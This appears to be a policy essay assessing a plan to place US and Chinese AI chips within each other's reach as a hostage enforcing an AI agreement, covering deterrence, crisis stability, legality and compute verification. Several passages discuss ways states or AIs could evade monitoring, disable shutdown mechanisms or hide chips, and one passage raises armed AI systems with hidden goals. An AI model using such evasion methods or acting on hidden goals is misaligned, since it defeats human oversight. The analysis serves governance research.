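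The critique's author adds in the comments that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear signal. Radar can detect approaching missiles, and each side knows the other can detect them. An AI agreement would be more like a nuclear standoff in which a panel of experts who often disagreed had to decide whether anyone had launched. If a government doubted that the experts would ever agree, it would expect its rival to let some dangerous research pass, and it might also expect the rival to use the threat for an unrelated reason.

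Clearer rules could make part of the threat more believable. For example, the deal could define a breach as a country failing to publish its data centers' activity logs for 48 hours. Governments could agree that the logs had stopped without agreeing on whether the hidden research was dangerous. A government that carried out the threat could also tell its citizens which rule the other country had broken.

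This would not help against the new president in Kokotajlo's example, who breaks the deal openly. The deal would also need a rule against specified kinds of research, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves without human approval, and companies would soon find techniques just outside the definition. A panel could judge those cases, but a government would still have to carry out the punishment and accept the loss. Davidson suggests programming AI systems to bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. That would remove the risk that a government hesitates, but it would create new dangers.

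### A third AI power

The threat becomes harder to use when a third power can also build advanced AI, and Plan A is meant to let other countries catch up. By 2040, countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the world's compute, more than either country. Forethought considers a case in which Europe matches the two leaders in AI. Some of Europe's data centers would presumably be within America's reach and others within China's, so neither country could destroy them all alone.

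Suppose Europe had half of its chips near the United States and half near China, and started an intelligence explosion. If the United States destroyed the half it could reach, the explosion would take only about 1.6 times as long, by the AI Futures Project's fivefold rule. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the rest. Davidson worries more that China and Europe might start an intelligence explosion together, which the United States could not stop.

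Even if China opposed the European project, it might prefer to let the United States act first. Europe could retaliate against American chips within its reach, while China might benefit from the delay to the project without losing any chips of its own. The United States could reason the same way. If each waited for the other to act and bear the losses, Europe might not be punished at all.

Continue codes could solve part of this problem. If every European chip needed one code from the United States and another from China to keep running, either country could stop all of them by withholding its code. But either could then shut down Europe's AI over a private quarrel, and Europe would want the same control over American and Chinese chips. With five such powers, each chip would need codes from four foreign governments, and any one of them could stop it.

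## Could the arrangement make a crisis more dangerous?

In most years the United States and China would have little reason to interfere with each other's exposed data centers. Crisis stability depends on the few weeks when war seems possible and each government wonders whether the other is about to act. Such weeks may well come. Friedman points out that Plan A's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

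### A step short of war

Kokotajlo prefers third-country sites because a missile strike on Northern Virginia could easily start a world war. American commanders would have well under an hour to judge whether the missiles were nuclear and whether they were aimed at data centers or the government. People living nearby would die even if nobody misread the attack.

Mongolia has about 3.5 million people in an area more than twice the size of Texas, so a Chinese move against an American site there would endanger few of them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he wanted the destruction of chips to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp", though he admitted it could still lead to such a war.

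The sites would also give governments an option they now lack. A government that fears a rival's AI project can protest, impose sanctions or try sabotage, but the next step up is to bomb the rival's homeland. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to set out an escalation ladder, a known series of steps from mild to severe, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a general war. Destroying exposed chips would be a step just below an attack on the rival's homeland. Continue codes would add a milder step, because a government could stop its rival's chips for a day and then let them run again.

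Governments are more willing to take a step that is less likely to start a war, so exposed sites could raise the overall risk of war. Suppose that without exposed sites a government would strike its rival's homeland in one serious crisis out of 50, and that half of those strikes would lead to a major war. One crisis in 100 would then end in war. Suppose that with exposed sites it would instead destroy sites in a third country in one crisis out of five, and that a tenth of those acts would lead to war. One crisis in 50 would then end in war, twice as many as before, even though each act would be only a fifth as likely to lead to war. Kokotajlo would presumably answer that the economic loss is large enough to keep governments from acting that often.

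Destroying the exposed chips might not end the dispute either, because both countries would keep their older chips at home. If China still feared an American intelligence explosion, the remaining targets would be in places like Virginia, and China would no longer risk losing exposed chips by attacking them.

### Friedman's objection

Friedman argues that vulnerable sites can invite preemption (attacking because the rival seems about to attack), seizure, sabotage, or hasty destruction in a false alarm. He contrasts them with nuclear forces that survive a first strike. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in underground silos and on submarines. Neither could hope to disarm the other by attacking first, and a leader could wait to find out whether an alarming report was true. In 1960 the magazine introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* called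 for forces that would not have to be launched at the first alarm.

Friedman is right that a data center in Mongolia could not survive an attack, but an attacker would gain less from destroying it than from destroying a missile silo. A silo holds the weapon that would strike back, so destroying it makes the attacker safer. If China destroyed an American data center in Mongolia, American troops could still enter the Chinese sites in Canada and Washington could still stop sending codes, so China's chips would be no safer. Striking first gains a government very little as long as each side can only destroy chips and keeps its means of doing so outside the data centers its rival would attack.

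The objection is much stronger if the first to move can capture working chips or protect its own. Davidson, writing for Forethought, imagines a violator that has already disabled the shutdown mechanisms on its chips when it disrupts its rival's military operations and airdrops troops to defend its data centers. Plan A's choice of hosts makes the airdrop difficult, but it doesn't make the shutdown mechanisms harder to disable. American planes could reach Mongolia only through Chinese or Russian airspace, and Chinese planes would have to cross the Pacific and land troops in a NATO country next to the United States.

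Friedman also says that the sites would create "use-it-or-lose-it pressures". An owner that expects to lose its chips may run forbidden research on them while it still can, just as a general who expects to lose his missiles may launch them. If the owner expected troops within three days, it would have little to gain by starting a two-week intelligence explosion in 2033. In 2040, an intelligence explosion might take less than a day, so the owner could finish one before the troops arrived.

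The pressure to act first can arise without troops. Forethought notes that a country that fears a secret intelligence explosion elsewhere is tempted to start its own first.

### When fear becomes a reason to attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a modest chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side feared that the other might attack out of fear. He also asked whether this could happen between two rational players who understood their situation.

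The calculation starts with one government's choice. It has reason to strike first if:

chance that the rival will attack > cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first

Suppose a government would lose 50 units by striking first, because its rival would retaliate, and 80 units if its rival struck first. It loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. If the chance of an attack is *p*, it loses 80*p* on average by waiting, which is more than 50 once *p* is above 62.5%. If it would lose only 20 units by striking first, the threshold would fall to 25%.

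Suppose that countries A and B each see a 20% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own. Neither should strike, even at the lower threshold. But A must also consider that B might attack out of fear. If A thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that B would do so even with no other reason to attack, it must add a tenth of the remaining 80%, which brings the total to 28%. At a threshold of 25%, A now has a reason to strike, although B has done nothing. B can work this out, and its own estimate of the chance that A will attack will rise far above 28%.

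At a threshold of 62.5%, the same doubt would not give A a reason to strike. A would have one only if it thought B was more than 53% likely to attack out of fear.

The strongest argument for exposed data centers is that striking first would hardly help. If a government would lose 75 units by striking first and 80 by being struck, it would strike only if it thought an attack was more than about 94% likely. If one side could capture a site intact by surprise, that threshold could be much lower.

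### What moves the threshold

The sites' location and defenses, and what each country keeps elsewhere, all affect the two costs. The numbers below are again invented.

| Change for the government deciding | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Strikes if it thinks an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 | 62.5% |
| Its staff get enough warning to lock or wreck their chips | 50 | 65 | 77% |
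| It keeps current copies of its models at home | 50 | 70 | 71% |
| It has more chips at home | 35 | 65 | 54% |
| Its troops can capture the rival's site before the staff react | 20 | 80 | 25% |

Warning helps by leaving time to disable a site before the rival captures it. Trucks averaging 50 kilometers an hour would take about ten hours to reach a site 500 kilometers from the border, but helicopters flying at 250 would take only two. Staff who needed four hours to wreck their servers would have time only if the rival came by truck, while a remote lock would take seconds.

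Regular backups of the models also make a crisis safer, because they remove an advantage of striking first. A government planning to strike can save its work beforehand, while one taken by surprise loses whatever it has not already copied. But backups would let a violator continue its project elsewhere after losing the site, which would weaken enforcement somewhat.

Chips at home reduce a government's loss whether it or its rival strikes first. If they reduce both losses by 15 units, the threshold falls from 62.5% to 54%, because the same reduction is a larger share of the smaller loss. More chips at home could therefore make a government readier to strike. They could also make its rival less tempted to strike, because the rival would have less hope of crippling it by taking one site.

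Troops create the hardest problem. Forethought suggests that the United States should have no military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centers, and that other countries should accept the same rule. This would make it harder for an owner to defend a site while breaking the agreement. But the rule would require almost no change from China in Canada, where it has no forces nearby, while the United States has bases in South Korea, roughly 2,000 kilometers from Mongolia's capital. The two governments would have to decide whether that counted as near, a question on which South Korea would also have strong views.

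American politics might instead favor defending the sites. Brookings warns that the United States may take on new security commitments to protect AI clusters if ones that are slow to replace become concentrated abroad. Air defenses could protect a site in Mongolia from drones like those that hit Amazon's data centers in 2026, but they would also make it harder for China to destroy the site, and Plan A depends on China being able to do so.

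The rival's troops must be close enough to act in time, but far enough away that the owner doesn't live in constant fear of them. Chinese troops two days from the American site could interrupt a two-week intelligence explosion in 2033. By 2040, growth in compute would make an explosion too fast for them to interrupt from that distance, so China would want them closer, perhaps an hour away. That would make a surprise attack easier, because the Americans would have an hour's warning instead of two days.

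Continue codes avoid part of this conflict. A government can withhold them instantly from any distance, with no warning to the owner, but it captures nothing by doing so and can reverse the decision. The owner can still stop the rival's chips in return, so neither side gains much by going first.

### False alarms

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes the two errors a warning system can make. It can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so that nobody responds, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and provoke an accidental war. Spending more can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, stricter rules against one generally make the other more likely.

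Suppose that during a crisis American leaders see a 5% chance that China will move against the Mongolian site on a given day. Their sensors detect 95% of real attacks, but with soldiers on exercise and convoys on the roads, they also raise a false alarm on one peaceful day in 20. An alarm then has a 50% chance of being real. A government that required a 62.5% probability of a real attack before striking would wait for better information, while one that required only 25% would strike.

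The staff might have even less time to think. If wrecking the chips takes four hours and helicopters can arrive in two, someone has to give the order at least two hours before the helicopters take off. A manager might mistake a training exercise across the border for preparations for a raid and destroy equipment worth billions of dollars.

China could also misread the United States wrecking its own chips as preparation for an attack on the Chinese sites in Canada, since those chips were the hostage that was supposed to restrain the United States. Evacuating staff or copying out large amounts of data could give the same impression, even if the owner was only being careful.

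A reversible lock would make such mistakes much less damaging. The owner could lock the chips at the first report of helicopters, telephone Beijing, and restart them that afternoon if the alarm proved false. Friedman prefers crisis hotlines and concessions that governments can reverse, among other measures, to Plan A, and both would suit this situation. However, the lock would have to hold long enough to make capturing the chips pointless, or the owner would still want someone ready to destroy them.

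### A crisis over Taiwan

The dispute might have nothing to do with AI research, as in the war over Taiwan that Kokotajlo mentioned to 80,000 Hours. Suppose China blockades the island. Washington's estimate of the chance of a Chinese move against its Mongolian site might rise from 5% the month before to 40%, although neither country has broken any limit on AI. If Washington's threshold for acting were 62.5%, it would still wait, but if it were 25%, it would send troops to the Chinese sites in Canada, spreading a crisis in the Taiwan Strait to North America.

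A dispute over Taiwan and a dispute over the hosted chips could each make the other worse. A blockade would cut off Taiwan's packaging plants, making exposed chips harder to replace just as their owners began to fear losing them. Armed forces would also want more compute for intelligence and planning. If they used the exposed sites for this work, the enemy would have an ordinary wartime reason to attack them. An admiral near Taiwan who learned that China had stopped sending codes might conclude that an attack on his ships was a few hours away.

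The exposed chips could also discourage Beijing from starting the blockade, since it would expect to lose its Canadian sites. That loss would matter more in 2035, with much of the economy running on AI, than today. But European governments went to war in 1914 even though they had a great deal of property in each other's countries, and once fighting starts, the fear of losing a data center is unlikely to stop it.

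An agreement could require both governments to switch off all exposed chips for two weeks if either declared a crisis, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips were off. Neither government would then have to worry that the other was using those chips in a last rush to build superintelligence, and a false alarm would mean losing two weeks of computing. The rule would be hard to keep because both armed forces would be asking for more compute, and because the chips at home would keep running.

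Rivals can have selfish reasons to accept rules like this. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960) that a country can adopt measures against surprise attack without renouncing its national military policy. Cooperating with a potential enemy may even improve a country's own military position. China would be safer if American commanders had less reason to panic, whatever it thought of the United States.

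### Retaliation without human approval

Davidson proposes in the Forethought critique that, as compute grows and delay becomes more dangerous, AI systems should take over the decision to bomb a violator's data centers. The systems would act as soon as they detected a breach.

Automating the response would make the threat far more believable. If a country planning a breach thought human leaders would respond only half the time, replacing them with a system that responded 99% of the time would almost double its expected punishment.

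The risk of accidents would also grow. Suppose each country's system wrongly detected a breach on one day in 10,000. Over ten years, each would have about a 31% chance of attacking by mistake, and the chance that at least one would do so is about 52%. The victim's system would presumably treat the attack as a breach and retaliate, so one error could destroy both countries' exposed chips. To keep the combined risk below 1%, each system could make no more than about one such mistake in 2,000 years. Nobody could establish a rate that low by testing, especially for breaches that have never happened and that a clever rival would try to disguise.

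Some false alarms might be deliberate. A hacker who could fake the signs of a breach could make one country bomb the other, and a third country with few chips might welcome that. Forethought worries that violators could use millions of expert-level AIs to search the monitoring system for weaknesses, and proposes that AIs everywhere have safeguards against helping with this. The same search could find ways to trigger the bombing as well as avoid it.

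The arrangement would also give AI systems control of bombers, which is an awkward way to protect the world from uncontrolled AI. If the systems watching for a breach had hidden faults, or goals of their own, the agreement would have given them weapons and a standing order to use them. Davidson specifies that these systems must be highly reliable, but reliability would matter most in the agreement's later years, when the systems would be newer and more powerful and people would have had less time to learn how they fail.

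A less dangerous version would make only the code cutoff automatic. The chips would stop within minutes of a suspected breach, people would examine the evidence, and bombing would still need a president's order. At the error rate above, each country would face a mistaken shutdown about once every 27 years on average, which is tolerable if the chips restart the next day. But a violator might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in advance. The president would then have to decide whether to bomb, perhaps with only a few hours to do so.

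### Force on a host's territory

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. If Chinese troops entered Mongolia without its permission to destroy American chips, China would be violating this ban against Mongolia, however few people the troops hurt. The Charter permits force in self-defense if an armed attack occurs, or when the Security Council authorizes it, but either China or the United States could veto that authorization. Training a forbidden model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A government might claim that it was defending itself in advance against superintelligence, but many states reject such claims unless an attack is about to happen, and some reject them even then.

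The law looks different if the host agrees. A state may invite foreign troops onto its territory, so a treaty could let China enter a named site under stated conditions. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the host objects when the troops arrive. Turkey cited a 1960 treaty of guarantee when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and that argument is still disputed. The UN Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Kokotajlo spoke of annexing the data centers, but a right to enter them and disable the machines would serve his purpose and be much easier to defend in law.

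The UN Charter's ban on threats also matters, because Plan A depends on a standing threat. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. Without valid consent from Canada and Mongolia, the United States and China could therefore be violating the Charter before any troops moved.

Withholding a continue code is much harder to describe as force, since nobody crosses a border and nothing breaks. Most governments read "force" in Article 2(4) as armed force, not economic pressure. They might think differently about a cutoff that shut down hospitals or power stations, and by the late 2030s much of either country could depend on the exposed chips.

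## Would it strengthen or weaken verification?

Before a government shuts down its rival's chips or sends troops to destroy them, it has to find out whether the rival has broken the agreement. Cross-hosting helps with part of this, because the owner's rival or a nearby host can count the chips as they arrive and keep watching them if relations worsen. It reveals much less about what the chips are computing, and it gives both governments a new reason to hide chips at home.

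The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, including how a company trained a model, which safety tests it ran and how much compute it used. To verify an agreement that limits AI, inspectors have to establish that the declared chips are present and do only permitted work, and that no large undeclared stock of chips exists.

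*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that need access to the other country's sites, and those that need an agreement about the chips themselves. Cross-hosting lets a country do some verification alone that would otherwise need access to the other country's sites. Chinese inspectors would need Washington's permission to visit an American data center in Virginia. If the same data center were in Shanghai, Chinese customs officers could record every server that entered it, and the local power company could measure its electricity use.

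### Counting the declared chips

Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit each data center, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none left. They would only need to open a random sample of the servers. If 1% of the 12,500 servers at a large site were missing their chips, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

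Inspectors could count chips equally well in Virginia or Inner Mongolia, so counting alone is no reason to move them abroad. Location matters if the owner later wants the counting to stop. A government that keeps its chips at home can expel foreign inspectors on the day it leaves the agreement. If American chips were in Shanghai, the United States could not expel the Chinese police, so China would still know roughly how many chips were there and whether trucks were taking them away.

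Plan A's choice of Mongolia would give China a similar view of deliveries. Servers that reach Mongolia by land have to cross China or Russia, so Chinese customs officers could count many of them. The United States could not do the same for Chinese servers arriving at a Canadian port and would depend on Canada's records.

The host can also check the site's electricity use. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 similar chips should draw about 150 megawatts when fully busy. If the meter showed 225 megawatts, the host would have good reason to ask whether the building contained another 50,000 chips.

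Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds would mean the chip was no more than 500 kilometers away. This method works the same way in any country and needs no inspectors on site. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on this method.

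### Seeing what the chips do

A host can tell from a data center's power use that it is busy, but not whether the machines are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably use power data to tell one kind of work from another if a capable state were trying to mislead them.

They instead describe a form of accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of everything its chips did, inspectors check that the register is accurate, and the owner then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a serious violation. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, which provide 2.4 million chip-hours a day, and a forbidden training run would need 50 million. A run hidden in the unexplained hours would take almost three years if inspectors could not explain 2% of the site's hours, and 104 days if they could not explain 20%.

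Inspectors could check the register by running some of the recorded work again and seeing whether the results matched. But it would be difficult to find a computer for this that both governments trust. China would worry that an American machine might give false results, and the United States would worry that a Chinese one might copy its secrets. An exposed site would not solve this problem because it is not neutral, having been deliberately placed within one rival's reach.

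In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, proposes a way around it. In the proposed system, small devices on the network cables turn all the traffic into hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The rival receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data center. There each country's own computers repeat the work and compare their answers, and only an agreed verdict leaves the room.

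Random checks can catch a large project even if they cover few workloads. If the rival checked 1% of all workloads, a forbidden project that needed 500 of them would have less than a 1% chance of escaping every check. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Such a system could work on either country's soil, but it needs constant physical security to monitor who enters the building and check that nobody has rewired the devices. Direct exchange would put the rival's police just outside the building. The rival could then check the wiring more easily, but the owner would find it harder to believe that the police were only checking it.

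Cross-hosting helps more with a simpler method that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. The owner would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run a finished model for customers, but the slow connections would keep them from training a large one together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm this setup by examining the cables and network equipment, without reading any code, so a host with regular access to the building could do much of the checking.

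### What is ready now

Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and secret military use of the chips. One scheme they think could work would require new monitoring hardware in every data center, along with a separate data center that both sides had verified.

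Astral Codex Ten gives a more optimistic estimate, putting the technology for Plan A one to two years away. But work in 2026 is still small in scale. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips to record traffic and repeat computations. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes. *Fides*, an open-source version of one of the monitoring devices, cites Amodo's own review of the 17 engineering tasks its approach requires. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

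IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that government and industry together build a data center that outsiders can fully verify. Getting from one rack to a site with 12,500 servers would be a large step, even if every pilot succeeded.

| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is | What cross-hosting adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Usable now | The owner cannot expel the host's own inspectors |
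| Location checks by the chips | Chips are in the right region | Needs new or modified chips and better security | Almost nothing |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Large training runs are impractical | Needs minor changes to existing technology | The host can check the cables often |
| Recording traffic and repeating samples | Chips did the work their owner declared | Being tested on a small scale | Easier physical checks, but more fear of spying |
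| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claims, including hidden chips | Usable now | Little, since the best witnesses may be at home |

Scher and Thiergart stress that more access can often replace missing technology. How far depends on what the agreement forbids. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers a complete ban on large-scale AI research, and expects that declarations and physical inspections could enforce it without digital access to the machines. Inspectors could confirm that the research machines were off. Plan A allows limited research, so its inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted experiments from forbidden ones, and visits to the server hall would not be enough for that, however frequent.

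### The host as a spy

An inspector with enough access to find a violation may also be able to steal something. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the inspecting government and all its companies work together to steal the owner's model weights, code and training data.

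Cankaya worries about tampering as much as theft. Researchers have shown that a factory can build a flaw into a chip by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. The chip's layout stays the same, so the flaw is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronic instruments that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones. Cankaya therefore advises each country not to trust any information-processing chip that it did not make itself.

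Moving the data center to a third country wouldn't necessarily keep the rival away from the equipment. The Baker Institute (2025) warns that organizations linked to China may be able to influence power grids and 147 power plants in Southeast Asia, and describes an acute threat of coercion and spying through hardware. A data center in a friendly country there could still depend on the rival for electricity.

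These sources all treat spying by inspectors or through local infrastructure as a serious danger, but none considers how owners would respond to it under cross-hosting. An American company in Shanghai would probably want its own guards at the gate, its own technicians in the building and no Chinese officials near the servers. It might also want its own power plant, so that nobody could blackmail it by threatening to cut off the electricity. Each of these reasonable precautions would reduce the host's ability to count chips, inspect cables or meter power.

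China would also worry about espionage, because a large foreign site full of skilled engineers would be a good place to spy from. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. That advice would apply to the host's military bases as well as the owner's laboratories.

If the owner also kept its most secret projects at home, the rival could monitor ordinary commercial work more closely than the research most likely to break the agreement. Plan A partly avoids this problem by building all new data centers abroad, so that by the mid-2030s a project using only the older chips at home would be far behind.

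### Instruments on disputed ground

Monitoring equipment is useful in a dispute only if both sides still trust its readings. When a data center is in its owner's country, the rival may suspect the owner of tampering with the equipment. Under direct exchange, the owner may suspect the host instead. If China announced that its instruments in Shanghai had detected forbidden training, the evidence would come from a building surrounded by Chinese police, over cables on Chinese soil, and China would be entitled to take the chips.

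This objection is mostly an inference from how the systems work. Cankaya comes closest to raising it when he asks where the verifier should be and suggests that it might have a representative in or near the owner's data center. He leaves the question open, but says both sides would have to protect the connection between the instruments and the verifier against tampering.

A third country could provide guards who belonged to neither rival, but it would have its own interests. If Mongolia received rent and part-ownership in return for its land, it would lose both when the chips were destroyed, so its inspectors might be slow to find anything wrong. Mongolia also depends heavily on China for trade, so Washington might suspect its inspectors of finding whatever Beijing wanted.

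Cankaya's sealed room offers a partial remedy. Each country uses its own computers there, and no result leaves the room unless the computers agree. Neither the host nor the owner could fake a result alone, but either could block one by making its computers disagree. A disagreement would only start an investigation. Cankaya calls what that investigation should involve partly a political question and leaves it open.

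Teams of guards and inspectors from several countries would also help, since they could watch each other. They would have to be in place before a dispute began, because a host about to accuse its rival would have little reason to let in more witnesses.

### Reluctance to report

A country that announces its rival has cheated on an ordinary arms control agreement usually loses little by doing so, but under cross-hosting it may lose its data centers. If China reported an American breach, the dispute could end with each country destroying the other's chips, so Chinese officials would have a reason to look for an innocent explanation first.

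A government that doesn't intend to punish a breach would find it embarrassing to announce one. This follows from Davidson's point that governments may not want to carry out the threat, though no published work seems to make the argument about cross-hosting directly. The nearest remark is by a commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, who praises Plan A's verification but says the people who receive the evidence "can still explain it away".

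Cankaya expects the monitoring to screen millions of workloads a day, and points out that a mismatch does not show whether cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray caused it. Suppose the system screened five million workloads a day and wrongly flagged one in a million. Officials would receive five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If one real alarm came in the same year, after months of false ones, officials would be used to dismissing such reports.

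If a country knew this, it could expect its rival to dismiss a real violation as another malfunction. But treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, a danger Cankaya compares to the overconfident intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. He wants extensive testing to identify the common false alarms. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure in which the owner reveals more and more until both know whether an alarm had a technical or a deliberate cause.

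A host that wanted the chips might exaggerate a doubtful alarm, so the owner would call any accusation, even a true one, an excuse for theft. Other governments would have trouble deciding whom to believe, which would benefit the guilty party.

Individuals could be reluctant to report violations too. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, because employees can reveal much that instruments miss. But an American engineer in Mongolia who reported her own company might bring Chinese troops to the building where her friends worked. She would be more likely to speak up if the first consequence was an inspection or a temporary shutdown.

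An international body with no chips at risk could announce the findings instead. It would still need the two governments' instruments and access to their sites, but neither president would have to decide whether publishing an awkward result was worth the risk to their country's chips.

### A reason to hide chips

A rival that inspects an exposed site learns almost nothing about chips kept elsewhere. Inspecting a data center in Shanghai, for example, would not show China what is in warehouses in Nevada. Harack and colleagues note that proving a negative is especially hard, since a country that shows inspectors its declared chips still cannot show that it has no others.

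Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Cross-hosting could make this easier. If every new chip had to go to an exposed site, a chip found anywhere else would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't need to determine what it was being used for. If 10,000 chips left a factory for Mongolia and 9,950 arrived, inspectors would know that 50 were missing.

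But the same rule makes hiding chips more attractive. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that the agreement will collapse and it will lose all its exposed chips, and a 5% chance that inspectors will find and confiscate any given hidden chip. It would expect to keep 80 of every 100 exposed chips and 95 of every 100 hidden ones. A penalty worth three more chips for each one found would cancel this advantage. The owner also can't rent out hidden chips or use them openly, so they are less attractive while the agreement lasts.

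This incentive is an inference. Exposure could lead even a government that meant to obey every limit to hide chips as insurance, in case its rival destroyed the rest. The rival could not know that the hidden chips were only insurance. Writers on secret projects usually worry instead about a government that wants to build dangerous AI. Plan A weakens the incentive to hide chips as insurance by leaving each country its older chips, which are declared but not under threat.

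The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute before a deal (80% range), according to a commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year in advance, that both governments do their part competently, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence. The commenter puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though a reply says this does not yet allow for detection. That median is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the compute smuggled into China through 2025.

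Whether small hidden stocks matter depends on how well scattered chips can work together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralized training run was only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. Harack and colleagues assume that scattered sites will eventually train models almost as efficiently as a single large one, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too. An agreement meant to last until 2040 should probably follow their assumption.

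### Detection within hours

In a critique for Forethought, Davidson warns that if detecting a violation took several days, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or far enough along for the violator to keep a decisive lead after losing its data centers. He also doubts that monitoring could be highly reliable against a state trying to defeat it.

If inspectors reviewed a site's records once a month, a breach that began at a random time would go unnoticed for 15 days on average, longer than the two weeks an intelligence explosion might take in 2033. Daily reviews would reduce the average to 12 hours, but an explosion in 2040 might take less than a day.

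Cankaya's design records evidence continuously, but inspectors examine it later. One advantage is that they can recheck old records with better software, and a cheat cannot know what they will look for next year. The risk of being caught is meant to deter cheating, but it might not deter a state that expects to have superintelligence by the time inspectors find the evidence.

Plan A would make nearly all AI research public as it happens, which the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls total research transparency. Companies would train models only in research data centers, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure the machines logged their activity. Separate data centers would run approved models for customers. Model weights and some training data would stay secret, but the public could ask for almost anything else, including code, experiments and the written reasoning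 of AI systems. Anyone could also buy time on the research machines and test a model still in training.

The aim is to have thousands of outsiders looking for violations instead of a few overworked auditors. A company planning a forbidden training run could not predict which analyses the public would do. Its competitors would also have less reason to develop risky techniques, since they would have to share any advantage immediately.

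Not everything would be published, because the plan limits the information leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second, or 86 gigabytes a day, to keep weights from leaking. People would bid for this capacity, and everyone could read whatever the winners took out. A sign of cheating might therefore stay in the internal records until somebody thought to ask for it. Outsiders could have an AI system search those records and send out a short report, which would make much better use of the capacity.

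Public research would also shorten the time a violator needed. Forethought points out that companies would keep publishing algorithms that the governments would then ban as too dangerous. The longer the agreement lasted, the more of these banned methods a violator could adopt at once. Faster detection would help only if it gained more time than these methods saved the violator.

On the other hand, openness reduces the damage a spying host can do, because there are fewer secrets to steal. The AI Futures Project's very rough guesses are that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under total transparency, 47% if researchers and auditors worked inside a secure boundary and sent out only approved reports, and 14% even if nobody could leave. An American company that already published most of its methods would have less to fear from Chinese inspectors in its building, though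 it would still have to guard its weights.

None of this requires the chips to be on foreign soil. The same logs, auditors and public databases could operate in Virginia, so Plan A's best answer to slow detection depends very little on cross-hosting. A rival can respond to a breach faster if it is nearby, but it still has to detect the breach first.

Companies and governments also seem unlikely to publish so much. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR, calls the idea "a very tall order" and predicts a more limited system in which independent auditors examine companies' work. Fewer people would then see the evidence, and they would need access to the sites to collect it. In direct exchange, host-country police could stop the auditors at the gate.

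## Would governments agree to this, or prefer another safeguard?

Neither the United States nor China seems to have proposed putting its own AI chips within the other's reach, and both are trying to keep more compute at home. Direct exchange would need only those two governments' consent, while Plan A would also need Canada's and Mongolia's, along with money from companies that would rather build elsewhere.

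### Current policy in Washington and Beijing

On November 20, 2026, President Trump announced that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centers abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said he would not allow a planned site in Finland. He gave no rate or starting date and had not yet told his officials. He said that otherwise "China will take all of them". He may have meant that China would win the business rather than seize the buildings, but a president with either fear would be hard to persuade to build in Mongolia.

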